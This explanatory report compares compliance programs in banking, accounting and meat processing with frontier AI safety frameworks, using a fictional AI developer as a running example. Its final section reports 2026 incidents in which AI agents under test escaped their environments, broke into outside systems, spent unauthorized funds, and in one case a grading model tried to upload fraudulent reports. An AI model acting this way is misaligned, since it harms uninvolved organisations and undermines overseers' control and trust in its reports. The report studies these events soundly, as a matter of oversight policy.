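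Corran must now send FinCEN a suspicious-activity report. eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* requires one for transactions of at least $5,000 when the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that they involve illegal funds, are meant to evade the reporting rules, or have no apparent lawful purpose. Corran has 30 days to file after first detecting the facts, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect, and it must phone the authorities immediately if the scheme is ongoing. It may not tell Tansy about the report, and Tansy cannot successfully sue it for filing one.

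FinCEN (2025) counted 4.7 million of these reports in fiscal year 2024, about 12,870 a day. According to the IRS, teams of investigators covering 94 federal court districts meet regularly to look for leads in the reports. A report that means little by itself can become useful if four other banks have reported the same electronics dealer.

### Who checks the bank

Corran's program needs an independent tester. FFIEC's *BSA/AML Independent Testing*, part of the federal bank regulators' shared manual, allows an employee to do the testing if they have no role in the work under review. The tester should report directly to the board or to a committee made up mostly of outside directors. There is no fixed schedule, but the manual gives every 12 to 18 months as an example. The tester considers both whether Corran follows its procedures (a compliance audit) and whether those procedures fit its risks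 (an adequacy assessment).

Corran's regulator then examines the program on FinCEN's behalf. Its staff confirm that the board has approved the written program, but FFIEC's *Assessing the BSA/AML Compliance Program* treats reading the document as only a first step. Examiners also test what the bank does in practice, and they can read the independent tester's working papers. An examiner might pull the Tansy file and ask why the alert waited three weeks for an analyst. The OCC (2025), which regulates national banks, has issued procedures that let examiners look less closely at a community bank if its risks are low or its tester has done good work.

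All of this depends on the bank answering questions honestly. In July 2026, the Swedish bank Swedbank and its New York branch agreed to pay $50 million to New York's Department of Financial Services, which now houses the state's AI office. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) notes that the penalty was for withholding information from the regulator, not for the underlying conduct.

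### What makes a bank's program effective

More than fifty years after the Bank Secrecy Act passed, its program rules still contain no standard for effectiveness, as FinCEN (2026) acknowledges. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has complained that supervisors fill the gap with a "zero-tolerance focus on process and documentation".

In April 2026 FinCEN proposed a rule that distinguishes between failing to "establish" a program, which means designing it poorly, and failing to "maintain" one, which means not carrying out a good design. Regulators could act on any failure of design. If the design was sound, though, they could take significant action against the bank only for a significant or systemic failure to carry it out, and they would normally have to give FinCEN 30 days' notice. Corran would run little risk of such action for filing the Tansy report two days late, but it would run a serious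 risk if it employed so few analysts that thousands of alerts went unread. The Federal Reserve proposed a matching rule in July, and Morrison Foerster still described these rules as proposals in late October.

The proposal would also narrow the tester's role. According to FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026), auditors should apply objective criteria and not substitute their own judgment for the bank's. FinCEN reasons that banks know their customers and risks better than the government does. The Treasury is thus trying to restrain discretion in this part of banking, while Wills and others recommend bank-style discretion for AI.

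Even under the proposal, a program would count as effective if the bank had designed it reasonably and carried it out in all material respects. The definition does not depend on how much laundering the program stops, which nobody can measure, so meeting it does not guarantee results. In December 2026, international evaluators concluded that the United States was falling short against money laundering (Appel 2026, *Weak US AML rules leave financial system vulnerable to criminals*).

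FinCEN says it will not accept "paper programs". In its example, a program is not reasonably designed if the bank's own testing shows that a type of customer is high-risk and the bank keeps treating it as low-risk. An examiner can find this fault by comparing what the bank learned with what it did, without knowing the right level of risk. Similarly, an AI supervisor could object without a theory of acceptable risk if Larkfield's trial showed that its model gave biology graduates substantial help and Larkfield added no safeguards. This approach favours companies that avoid finding out about risks, so the supervisor would also have to judge the quality of the trial.

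### Section 404: checking the controls over a company's accounts

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. Under Section 404, management must assess every year whether the company's internal control over financial reporting is effective, and at larger listed companies an outside auditor must also give its own opinion on whether it is.

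Pell, a fictional furniture maker, pays its managers bonuses based on annual sales. It may count a sale only after the furniture has shipped, so one risk is that staff will record January's sales in December. To prevent this, a manager reviews the last week of sales, and the billing system blocks an invoice until the warehouse scans the shipment.

Management first asks whether these controls would catch a sale recorded too early if they worked as intended. It then tests whether they worked during the year. It has to measure the controls against a recognised framework, and most US companies use one published by COSO, a group of accounting and finance associations. The auditor runs separate tests. It might follow one order from the customer's signature to the ledger and then check a sample of invoices.

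Suppose the auditor finds that any of forty employees can switch off the block on invoices. The auditor doesn't need to show that anyone has done so to report a "material weakness". A company has a material weakness if there is a reasonable possibility that its controls will fail to prevent or catch a material error in time. An error is material if it would matter to a reasonable investor. If Pell has even one such weakness, its management cannot call its controls effective, Pell must disclose the problem, and the auditor must issue an adverse opinion. A single missing signature on the manager's review would probably count as a lesser deficiency.

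This is a useful precedent for AI because the auditor reports a safeguard as inadequate before it has failed. An assessor who found a way around Larkfield's classifier could likewise report it before anyone used it to make a weapon. But Pell's auditor has accounting rules that define a correct figure, and can estimate the size of a possible error in dollars. Nobody has an equally settled way to decide whether a flaw in a classifier creates a "reasonable possibility" of a catastrophe.

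Section 404 also covers only controls over financial reporting, so Pell could earn a clean opinion while selling cots that collapse. Because companies like Pell choose and pay their own auditors, Congress created a public board to inspect accounting firms.

### HACCP: controlling hazards in a meat plant

In the 1960s the food company Pillsbury worked with NASA and the US Army on meals for astronauts. Testing the finished food was a poor way to prove it safe, because the tests destroyed the samples and the untested packets might still be contaminated. So Pillsbury and its partners moved the checks into the production process. Their method became known as hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP).

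The Department of Agriculture adopted a rule in 1996 requiring meat and poultry plants to use HACCP, three years after an outbreak linked to undercooked hamburgers at the Jack in the Box restaurant chain killed four children. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires it for seafood and juice. A plant that makes cooked chicken strips would apply its seven principles roughly like this:

1. It analyses the hazards and concludes that salmonella on the raw chicken needs control.
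2. It picks the critical control points, the steps at which it can remove a hazard. Here that is the oven.
3. It sets a critical limit. The centre of every strip must reach 74°C.
4. It monitors the limit. A worker probes some strips every half hour.
5. It corrects deviations. If the 10:30 reading is 70°C, the plant holds everything it has cooked since the 10:00 reading, recooks or destroys it, and repairs the oven.
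6. It verifies that the system works, for instance by calibrating the thermometers and watching the worker take readings.
7. It keeps records of all this and reviews them before the chicken leaves the plant.

The 74°C limit is based on measurements of how quickly salmonella dies at different temperatures. Federal rules require that the process for fully cooked poultry cut salmonella by a factor of ten million, or do something equivalent, but they let the company choose the method. A plant can use the measurements to show that cooking at a lower temperature for longer is just as safe. AI has no comparable measurements. Larkfield's alert line of 70% correct answers reflects its biologists' judgment, and no published curve connects that score to a probability of harm.

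The department does not approve a plant's plan in advance, but its inspectors visit processing plants at least once per shift. They read the records, observe the work and can take their own measurements. They can also find the whole system inadequate, for example because staff are not doing the monitoring or because contaminated food has left the plant. Inspectors can stop production by withholding the department's mark of inspection, which the plant needs to sell meat. Seafood plants also follow HACCP, but FDA inspectors visit them far less often.

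HACCP is most vulnerable at the first step, when a plant identifies hazards. If the plant overlooks one, the food may still make people ill even if every later check works. In 2002, after new evidence showed that a dangerous strain of E. coli was more common in cattle than people had thought, the department told beef plants to reassess their plans. An agency that sees evidence from a whole industry can correct a mistake that many companies share. After OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, an AI agency with the power to order reassessments could have told every developer to recheck its test environments.

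### How prosecutors judge a compliance program

The US Justice Department has more general criteria for assessing programs, which prosecutors use after misconduct when deciding whether to charge a company, what penalty to seek and whether to insist on an outside monitor. The criteria do not require any company to have a program. The September 2024 version of the department's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* is organised around whether a program is well designed, has enough resources and authority, and works in practice.

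If a customer used Larkfield's model to try to make a pathogen, investigators applying these criteria would assess the program's design by asking how Larkfield had identified its risks and whether its safeguards matched them. They would assess its resources by asking whether the safety team could get computing time and speak to the board without going through the head of sales. Under the 2024 version, prosecutors also compare the technology a company uses to win business with the technology it uses to detect risks. To assess how the program worked in practice, investigators would ask how Larkfield had handled earlier warnings, whether it had traced the cause of past failures, and whether a manager who ignored a test result had still received a bonus.

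The questions match the ways programs tend to fail. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Navigating AI Compliance, Part 1* sorted eleven past failures, in fields from nuclear power to finance, into three groups. In the first, company leaders lacked commitment to compliance. In the second, procedures and training did not support the company's policies. In the third, an employee or an automated system failed to do what the process required. Reading the written program would reveal few of these problems.

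An AI supervisor could use most of the criteria as a list of things to examine, but if it assessed Larkfield before any harm, it would have to judge the company's compliance program without a failure to investigate. Prosecutors usually know what went wrong and can work backwards to the control that should have caught it. Even then, their guidance warns them not to assume that a program was bad merely because misconduct occurred.

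### The same elements in an AI safety framework

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studied seven US security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It found that compliance suffers when the body in charge lacks capacity, or when the requirements, checks or enforcement are weak. AI safety frameworks already contain much of what companies do under these older regimes, but they involve less outside checking.

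| Element | Bank program | Section 404 | HACCP in meat plants | AI safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Responsible officer** | A designated compliance officer | Chief executive and finance chief certify the controls | A responsible official signs the plan | Some developers name one, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer |
| **Risk assessment** | Risks from customers, products and places | Ways the accounts could be materially wrong | Hazard analysis | Risk domains, capability thresholds and model evaluations |
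| **Controls** | Identity checks and transaction monitoring | Approvals, system blocks and reviews | Critical control points with measured limits | Deployment safeguards and weight security |
| **Testing of the program** | Independent tester, who may be an employee | Management tests, then the auditor | Validation, calibration and record review | Voluntary at some developers, and an annual audit in Illinois from 2028 |
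| **Reporting** | Confidential reports of suspicious activity | Public disclosure of material weaknesses | Records open to inspectors | Published frameworks and risk summaries, and reports of critical incidents |
| **Outside check** | Examination by bank regulators | Auditor's opinion, at larger companies | Inspectors on site at least once per shift | Illinois audit of compliance only; the EU's AI Office can also judge adequacy |

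Although the labels are similar, a developer's "testing" mostly means testing the model, whereas a bank's tester examines the compliance program itself. A single officer may also not be enough. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) noted that financial firms give each type of risk its own owner and have the owners meet as a committee, which was not standard practice among AI developers at the time.

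Several elements, including the duties to identify customers and report suspicious activity, have no counterpart in the three state laws. Larkfield voluntarily vets the laboratories that use its model without the classifier. If a user opened accounts under three names and asked forty blocked questions about a pathogen, Larkfield could ban the user and tell nobody, and the user could move to a competitor. A confidential reporting system with protection from lawsuits would let officials connect such attempts across companies. It would also send people's private conversations to the government, and if companies filed reports at anything like the volume banks do, most would probably concern students, novelists and curious people. The case for such a system is strongest when the request is specific and the possible harm is very large.

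Staff training is also missing from the ten topics that New York and Illinois require a framework to cover, but it would be easy to add. Routine examination by officials would be harder, because it takes legal powers and a trained staff, and no US agency has both for frontier AI. An agreed measure of adequacy, like the poultry rule's ten-million-fold reduction or the auditor's test for a material weakness, would be the hardest to add. It depends on research to show which score on a biology test is safe, and a legislature can't produce that result by law as it can require a developer to name an officer or open its records next year.

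## Do mandatory compliance programs reduce harm?

Some mandatory compliance programs reduce harm, usually by a modest amount. The best evidence comes from factories, workplaces and food plants, where researchers could count pounds of chemicals, injured workers or contaminated samples. The evidence for anti-money-laundering programs is much weaker. These programs are expensive, and published estimates suggest that criminals keep nearly all of their money.

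A program's effect is hard to isolate because legislatures usually impose a program on a whole industry at once. If accidents then fall, the decline could be due to the program, new equipment, or a trend that began years earlier. Researchers therefore look for a comparison group of similar companies that did not face the requirement, or for cases in which officials chose companies by lottery.

### Factories that had to write a plan

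In the early 1980s a cluster of childhood leukaemia cases emerged in Woburn, Massachusetts, and many residents blamed toxic waste. Campaigners later seemed likely to win a ban on many chemicals, so industry negotiated a milder law, which Coglianese and Nash describe in *Management-Based Strategies* (2006). From 1989, factories had to trace their use of toxic chemicals and write a plan to reduce it. A state-authorised planner had to certify each plan, but the factory did not have to carry it out or meet any target. The law demanded less than California's SB 53, which requires developers to follow their own frameworks.

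Fourteen states adopted laws of this kind. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used the differences between states to study just over 31,000 manufacturing plants. Plants that had to plan cut their total toxic releases more than other plants did and were more likely to change their production to avoid creating pollution. In later reviews, Coglianese put the extra reduction at nearly 30% and reported that it faded after about six years. That is a large effect for a law that only made managers study their own factories. Some managers probably found that they were wasting chemicals they had bought.

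The study has weaknesses. The states were not a random sample, and those that passed planning laws may have been putting other pressure on polluters too. Bennear measured releases in pounds, so a pound of a mild solvent counted the same as a pound of something deadly. The plants also reported their own releases, and a plant that used less than a set amount of a chemical did not have to report it, so it could drop out of the figures while still polluting. In a 2008 article, *What Do We Really Know?*, Bennear estimated that this reporting threshold could explain up to 40% of the apparent fall in releases in Massachusetts.

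A second study of the same programs, *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, used differences in when states adopted them and also found strong evidence that the programs can affect pollution. It warns that when regulators monitor factories more closely, self-reported releases can rise or fall depending on whether regulators can check the reports, and that a rise may only mean factories are reporting more honestly.

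The chemical industry's own scheme, Responsible Care, had more puzzling results. Members of the trade association had to assess their accident risks and write plans, but for years no outsider checked their work. In two articles published in 2013, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger compared members' plants with similar non-member plants from 1988 to 2001. Members' plants released about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, but had far fewer accidents. One possible reason is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while much of the damage from pollution falls on the neighbours. If so, a company needs less outside pressure to prevent harms it would suffer itself.

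### Contamination in meat plants

When the Department of Agriculture required meat and poultry plants to adopt HACCP, the hazard-control method described earlier, it also began testing their raw products for salmonella. It based the standard for each product on the share of samples contaminated before the rule, such as 20% for chicken and 7.5% for ground beef. *Testing for Salmonella in Raw Meat and Poultry Products*, by Bonnie Rose and colleagues (2002), covers 98,204 samples that inspectors took from 1998 to 2000. Contamination was lower than before the rule in most product categories, and over 80% of the completed sets of samples met the standard.

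This was a before-and-after comparison without a control group. Plants were also adding antimicrobial rinses and doing more tests of their own, and the authors said only that the decline "may partly reflect" such improvements. The figures don't show how much of the decline came from the written plans and how much came from the knowledge that an inspector would test the meat.

Cleaner meat also did not clearly make people healthier. In 2011 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that salmonella infections had not fallen in 15 years, while infections with a dangerous strain of E. coli, O157, had dropped by nearly half. People also catch salmonella from eggs, vegetables and pets, so the national rate is a crude measure of what happens in meat plants. The department's greater legal power over E. coli O157 may also explain part of the difference. It had treated ground beef containing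 that strain as illegal to sell since 1994, but in 2001 a federal appeals court ruled, in a case brought by the Texas company Supreme Beef, that it could not shut down a plant merely for failing the salmonella tests.

The evidence on juice is a little more direct. Travis Minor and Matt Parrett (2017) studied the Food and Drug Administration's juice rule and estimated that HACCP prevented roughly 500 illnesses a year. Juice causes few recorded outbreaks, so the estimate could easily be inaccurate.

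### Inspections by lottery

Since 1991, California has required nearly every employer to maintain a written program for preventing injuries. The state's safety agency also chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection, which created something close to an experiment. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that the agency inspected between 1996 and 2006 with 409 similar ones that it could have picked but did not.

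Injuries fell by 9.4% and their cost fell by 26% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others. The researchers found no sign that the inspected employers lost sales, cut jobs or went out of business more often. The law required both groups to keep a program, so the study measures the added effect of an inspection, not the effect of the program itself.

The estimate is imprecise because it is based on 818 workplaces. The researchers also counted injuries from workers' compensation claims, which an employer can discourage. But the same three researchers found almost the same effect in a larger federal program. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023), they found that each randomly assigned federal inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a 9% reduction. They calculated that officials could have prevented more than twice as many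 by using injury records or statistical predictions to choose the workplaces.

The effect of a mandatory program also depends on what inspectors look for. John Mendeloff and colleagues at the research organisation RAND evaluated California's injury-prevention requirement in 2012. About a quarter of inspections led to a citation under it, and in four out of five of those cases the inspector cited only the lack of a proper written program. Those citations had no visible effect on injuries. In the remaining cases, about 5% of all inspections, the inspector found that the employer was failing to do something specific, such as train its workers, fix hazards or investigate accidents. At those workplaces the injury rate fell by more than 20% over the next two years. Part of that fall may be chance, since a workplace that has just had an unusually bad year often improves anyway. Even so, the results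 suggest that employers will do no more than produce a document if that is all they have to do.

An agency could issue the first type of citation by checking whether Larkfield had published a framework covering all ten topics. To issue the second type, it would have to find out whether the company had investigated the two ways its testers had found to get around its biology classifier.

### How much criminal money do bank programs stop?

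In 2020 Ronald Pol, a researcher in New Zealand, published *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* Pol compared an estimate of what criminals earn worldwide, about $3 trillion a year, with the roughly $3 billion that authorities recover from them. On these figures the authorities intercept about 0.1%, and Pol concluded that anti-money-laundering policy is responsible for less than that. Pol also put the cost to banks and other businesses at around $300 billion a year, a hundred times the sum recovered.

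Each of these numbers is open to question. Estimates of criminal income rest on rough assumptions about the share of the economy that criminals control. Michael Levi, Peter Reuter and Terence Halliday concluded in *Can the AML system be evaluated without better data?* (2018) that existing data did not allow a proper evaluation. The global cost is extrapolated from industry surveys and includes work that banks would do anyway to protect themselves from fraud. In 2020, the US Government Accountability Office studied eleven American banks and found that compliance with the Bank Secrecy Act accounted for about 2% of operating expenses at the smallest three and less than 1% at the largest three.

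The basic finding holds even with large errors in the estimates, though. If criminals earned only $1 trillion, authorities would still be recovering just 0.3% of it. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized around 0.2% of the money laundered through the financial system. Europol (2016) estimated in *Does crime still pay?* that authorities in the European Union ultimately confiscated about 1.1% of criminal proceeds.

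A better objection is that confiscation is the wrong test, because governments also want bank reports to help them catch people. From a survey, the Accountability Office estimated that 72% of staff at six federal law enforcement agencies had used the reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. If the rules make laundering slower and more expensive, they may also deter some crimes, which would not show up in any statistics.

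This objection is fair, but it only shows that the programs might work. Nobody has compared similar countries or banks with and without the programs in a way that shows how much crime the programs prevent. Defenders argue mostly from how often investigators consult the reports, and critics argue from a ratio in which both numbers are guesses. An AI agency would benefit from deciding early what to measure.

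### Bank of America

In FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026), Bank of America admitted that it had wilfully violated the Bank Secrecy Act from at least January 2018 to July 2025. The bank had a compliance officer, an audit function, specialist staff and its own monitoring software, but it admitted that its program fell below the legal minimum. "Wilfully" here includes reckless disregard and wilful blindness, so FinCEN did not have to prove that anyone knew the bank was breaking the law.

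The failure centred on software called Event Processor. Legal 500's *Record Penalty Against Bank Of America* (2026), an account of the order, explains that the system scored each alert and added up each customer's scores. It generally opened an investigation only if the total reached 20 points within 13 months. Staff had originally chosen that threshold by judgment. Some high-risk signs earned just one point, so a customer who triggered nineteen such alerts in a year could escape investigation.

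The bank tested this threshold by having investigators review samples of customers who fell just below it. Between 38% and 45% of these cases warranted a suspicious-activity report. Earlier tests of cases just above the threshold had produced a figure of about 34%, according to Compliance Podcast Network's *BOA Part 2*. The bank therefore had evidence that the threshold did not separate suspicious customers from innocent ones.

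The bank kept the threshold until December 2023. In 2021 it had changed its scoring in a way that reduced investigations, and it called the resulting loss of reports "permissible". In 2023 the head of financial crimes told a senior manager to repeat a test that had gone badly, and the second test found that the system was "working as intended". When the bank lowered the threshold, it expected to conduct twice as many investigations and need about 750 more staff. A limited search of old cases then found nearly 8,900 reports that it should have filed, covering almost $4 billion in transactions. FinCEN concluded that the delay had probably saved the bank hundreds of millions of dollars.

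The bank's problems extended beyond its software. From 2020 to 2025, two online car-auction businesses deposited more than 680,000 money orders. Many were consecutively numbered and for amounts just under $3,000, the threshold at which a buyer must show identification. This matches a known laundering method in which criminals buy cars with their money and export them. In 2022, compliance staff recommended closing one customer's accounts after more than a hundred cases. The customer's relationship managers objected that it was "a large and valued client", and the bank adopted a plan to reduce the risk instead.

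The OCC found that the bank's audit function had also missed long-standing problems in the program, which government examiners later uncovered. Citing the OCC's order, Crowley and Priamursky (2026) report in *What A $1.2 Billion Lesson Means For Your AI Strategy* that 18% to 44% of the suspicious activity the system captured between 2019 and 2023 never reached an investigator. In 2024, 200,000 alerts had nobody assigned to them.

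FinCEN set the penalty at $1.2 billion and counted the OCC's $750 million fine towards it. The bank replied that it had invested billions of dollars in technology and assigned thousands of employees to fighting financial crime. The bank ran an expensive program but kept it too small to investigate what it detected.

Outside pressure eventually changed the threshold, but slowly. In December 2024 the OCC had ordered the bank to fix its program, in part because the bank had failed to correct an earlier deficiency. More than a year later the bank was still not passing on suspicious activity properly. Similarly, a unit of the Swiss bank UBS agreed in August 2026 to pay $125 million, largely because it had not made the changes it promised in 2018.

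Regulators pick such cases because something went badly wrong, so they don't show how often programs fail. The order also measures reporting failures rather than crimes. More than $5 billion in suspicious transactions went unreported or were reported to FinCEN late, but some may have been innocent, and a prompt report would not necessarily have led to an arrest.

### Compliance for show

Kimberly Krawiec, a law professor, named the general problem in a 2003 article, *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*. A company complies cosmetically when it sets up the visible parts of a program, such as a code of conduct, a hotline and a training course, mainly to look responsible and reduce its legal liability. Krawiec argued that courts and regulators rewarded companies for having internal programs despite little evidence that the programs deterred misconduct. Under federal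 sentencing guidelines, an effective program could help a company cut its fine by as much as 95%.

The theory explains why such programs can last. A judge can see a training record much more easily than a change in behaviour. Lawyers and consultants are paid to design programs, so they have little reason to question whether the programs work. They also fill in the details when the law is vague about what a company must do.

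Krawiec relied on studies that mostly compared companies with and without ethics programs. Those comparisons can mislead. A company may adopt a program because it has just been in trouble, which makes programs look useless, or because its managers already care about the law, which makes programs look more effective than they are. Many of the studies also recorded only whether a company had a code or a course, not how good it was. So Krawiec had stronger grounds for saying that nobody had shown these programs to work than for saying that they don't work.

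Accounting offers a narrower test. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires companies to report serious weaknesses in their financial controls before anything goes wrong. *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (Rice and Weber, 2012) looked at companies that later had to correct their accounts because of such weaknesses. Only a minority had reported the weakness while the accounts were wrong, and the rest had told investors that their controls were effective.

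Bank of America's program was only partly cosmetic, since thousands of people worked on it and it filed reports. Purely cosmetic programs are probably rare at large companies. The more common problem is a program that does real work until the work becomes expensive.

### Why activity can rise while harm does not fall

Activity measures count what a program does, such as hours of training provided or reports filed, while outcome measures count the harm the program should prevent, such as injuries or infections. Companies tend to track activity because the numbers are easy to collect and almost always go up.

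Banks can file more reports of suspicious customers without giving investigators more useful information. A regulator may fine a bank for failing to report a suspicious customer but is unlikely to fine it for reporting an innocent one, so a cautious bank files a report whenever it is in doubt. Suppose a bank sends 1,000 reports one year and 2,000 the next, and 50 are useful each year. Investigators then have twice as much to read for the same number of leads. In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, Előd Takáts (2011) showed mathematically that raising the fines for not reporting can leave the government with less useful information. The 4.7 million reports that FinCEN counted in a year might reflect good detection, a lot of crime or many overly cautious banks.

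Training completion rates have a similar weakness, because staff can meet a 98% target by clicking through to the last page of a course without learning the material. Even a count of violations is ambiguous, because a company that looks harder will find more of them.

An AI developer could easily fall into the same habit. Larkfield could report that its testers spent 4,000 hours attacking its biology classifier, twice as many as last year. It would be more useful to know how often the testers got through, how skilled they were, and whether their success rate was falling. Even the success rate is only a proxy for the real outcome, just as salmonella on chicken is a proxy for people falling ill.

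### Can better measurement fix this?

Hui Chen, who advised the Justice Department on corporate compliance, and Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School think much of it can be fixed. In *Why Compliance Programs Fail* (2018), they argued that companies treat compliance as box-ticking because they measure the wrong things. They recommended giving each part of a program a specific aim and checking whether it achieves that aim. A company that trains its sales staff to recognise a bribe should test whether they can do so afterwards, and check whether suspicious payments fall in the offices that took the course.

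Martinez, in *Do the DOJ's Sticks and Carrots Actually Work?*, describes the growing reliance on data and measurement as one of the most important recent developments in compliance, and cites Brandon Garrett and Gregory Mitchell's call for "evidence-based compliance". Their proposal is sensible. It answers the part of Krawiec's criticism about companies not knowing whether their programs work, since they can often find out cheaply, for instance by giving the training to half their offices first.

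It does less to address motive. A company that measures its own failures creates evidence that a prosecutor or a plaintiff's lawyer may later use, so it has a reason not to look. A company that does look may still not act. Bank of America investigated a sample of the cases below its threshold, which was a sound way to discover what its system was missing. The results were clear, but the managers who would have had to pay for 750 more investigators asked for another test.

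Measurement is therefore most useful when someone outside the company can see the results and insist on a response. An examiner with the sample results from 2022 could have demanded an explanation for the 20-point threshold. But the examiner would have needed to know that the tests existed and understand what they meant, which depends on staff as much as on legal powers.

### When programs work

The evidence is strongest for inspections. Two randomized studies, one in California and one nationwide, found that an inspection reduced injuries by about 9%. The RAND results suggest that inspectors achieve more by looking at what the employer does than by checking for a document, although that evidence is weaker because the citations were not randomly assigned.

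Inspection is not always necessary. The factories Bennear studied reduced their reported pollution under laws that required them to write plans but not to follow them. But those factories already had to publish their releases every year, so neighbours and journalists could watch the figures, and the improvement faded. Planning by itself seems to help most when a company has never studied the problem and can fix part of it cheaply. Frontier developers have been studying their risks since 2023, so they will probably learn less from having to write a plan than a factory using solvents did in 1990.

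The successful programs also have countable outcomes. There are good reasons to think this helps them work. When a meat plant fails a salmonella test, for example, both its managers and its inspector learn that it has a problem. But no study has compared similar programs with and without a measurable outcome, and researchers can only demonstrate success where there is something to count. Anti-money-laundering programs, whose outcomes are hard to count, may therefore be doing more good than anyone can show.

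For AI, the size of these effects matters as well as their direction. A 9% reduction in workplace injuries is well worth the cost of an inspection, but more than 90% of the injuries still happen. Researchers can detect a reduction that small only because injuries are common. If supervision cut the chance of an AI catastrophe by 9%, or by half, nobody could confirm it by counting catastrophes at a handful of developers.

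## How do the harms from frontier AI differ from corporate misconduct?

Most corporate misconduct is frequent, limited in size and already illegal. The catastrophes that safety frameworks address would be rare and enormous, and some might begin with conduct that no law forbids. Most of the victims would never have dealt with the developer. Smaller AI harms already happen. In 2026, for example, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the systems of uninvolved companies and governments while being tested.

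These differences make lawsuits, the main alternative to supervision, less effective. A company cannot pay for a harm many times larger than everything it owns, so the threat of having to pay doesn't deter it enough. Nuclear plants, chemical plants and banks can also cause losses far larger than they can pay for, and their regulators have found partial solutions.

### Comparing the harms

| | Typical corporate misconduct | Catastrophic harm from frontier AI |
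|---|---|---|
| **Frequency** | Recurs every year at many companies | Very rare, with no agreed case so far |
| **Size** | Usually within what the company can pay | Possibly far more than the company can pay |
| **Reversibility** | The company can often repay money or correct records | Nobody can undo deaths or recall copied model weights |
| **Who causes it** | Employees, or customers using the company's services | Outsiders who misuse a model, or the model itself, sometimes before release |
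| **Who bears it** | Often customers, investors or workers | Mostly strangers |
| **Does a law name it?** | Usually | Often only the final harm, such as a killing |

Boeing employees misled US regulators about flight-control software on the 737 MAX, and two crashes of that aircraft killed 346 people. But in a typical case of corporate misconduct, somebody inside the company gains by breaking a known rule. A manager at Pell, a furniture maker, might record sales early to earn a bonus. Pell can respond by teaching staff the rule, making it harder to break, and disciplining anyone who breaks it.

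Larkfield's managers would save time and money by doing less to prevent a pandemic, though nobody at the company would gain from the pandemic itself. The person who misused the model would probably be a stranger, and Larkfield's staff could contribute to the disaster even if they followed every rule they had. In this respect, the risk is more like an industrial accident than fraud, except that an attacker may be trying to cause the disaster.

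Estimates of the possible damage are mostly opinion. *The AI Legislation Stress Test*, an Australian exercise, asked 64 experts what would happen if criminals used advanced AI to gain dangerous capabilities. According to EIN Presswire's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), the overall answer was severe harm, which could mean 200 to 1,000 Australian deaths a year, but 42% of the experts chose a higher category, starting at 1,000 deaths. There is too little past experience to show easily which group is right.

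### The incidents of 2026

The best-documented case is the July breach of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no tampering with the public models on its site, but it still had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in outside investigators.

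When Hugging Face published that statement on July 16, it did not know whose model had attacked it. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on July 19, and two days later OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public that its own models were responsible.

OpenAI had missed earlier signs. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal team saw an agent reach the internet without permission in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp how serious this was. OpenAI also had software that monitors a model's written reasoning but had not run it on these tests. OpenAI later calculated that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

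The Australian case involved a much longer delay. On June 18, US time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal run by Medicare, the country's public health insurer. It obtained unpublished statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), but the company did not email the responsible agency until September 10, 84 days after the breach (Tom's Hardware, *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*).

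The government was slow too. OpenAI had emailed an inbox for tips from the public, where the message sat unread for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived. OpenAI has since begun monitoring tests in real time, and one of its executives told an Australian parliamentary committee that this had let it report another breach, in New South Wales, within 48 hours, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026).

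By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. Most dated from May or June, but OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). One agent downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website without permission. Another spent cryptocurrency from a wallet the testers had not given it. In a case from October 6, a model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings.

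Other developers have had similar problems. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had hacked into three organisations during testing, according to Mint's *‘Jailbreak-like...’: AI's ‘unexpected’ behaviour mounts concerns*.

The published cases cannot show how often agents misbehave, because the company chooses what to publish. OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders had reported them, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*. It also chose not to disclose that its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring, explaining that the episode was not a security incident. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection of cases from several developers, cannot rule out much more severe ones that companies missed or did not report.

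So far, the known damage from frontier AI is small compared with the damage from ordinary crime. The Medicare breach is not known to have exposed any personal data. In 2024, a cyberattack on MediSecure, an Australian prescription service, exposed personal and health information about 12.9 million people, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

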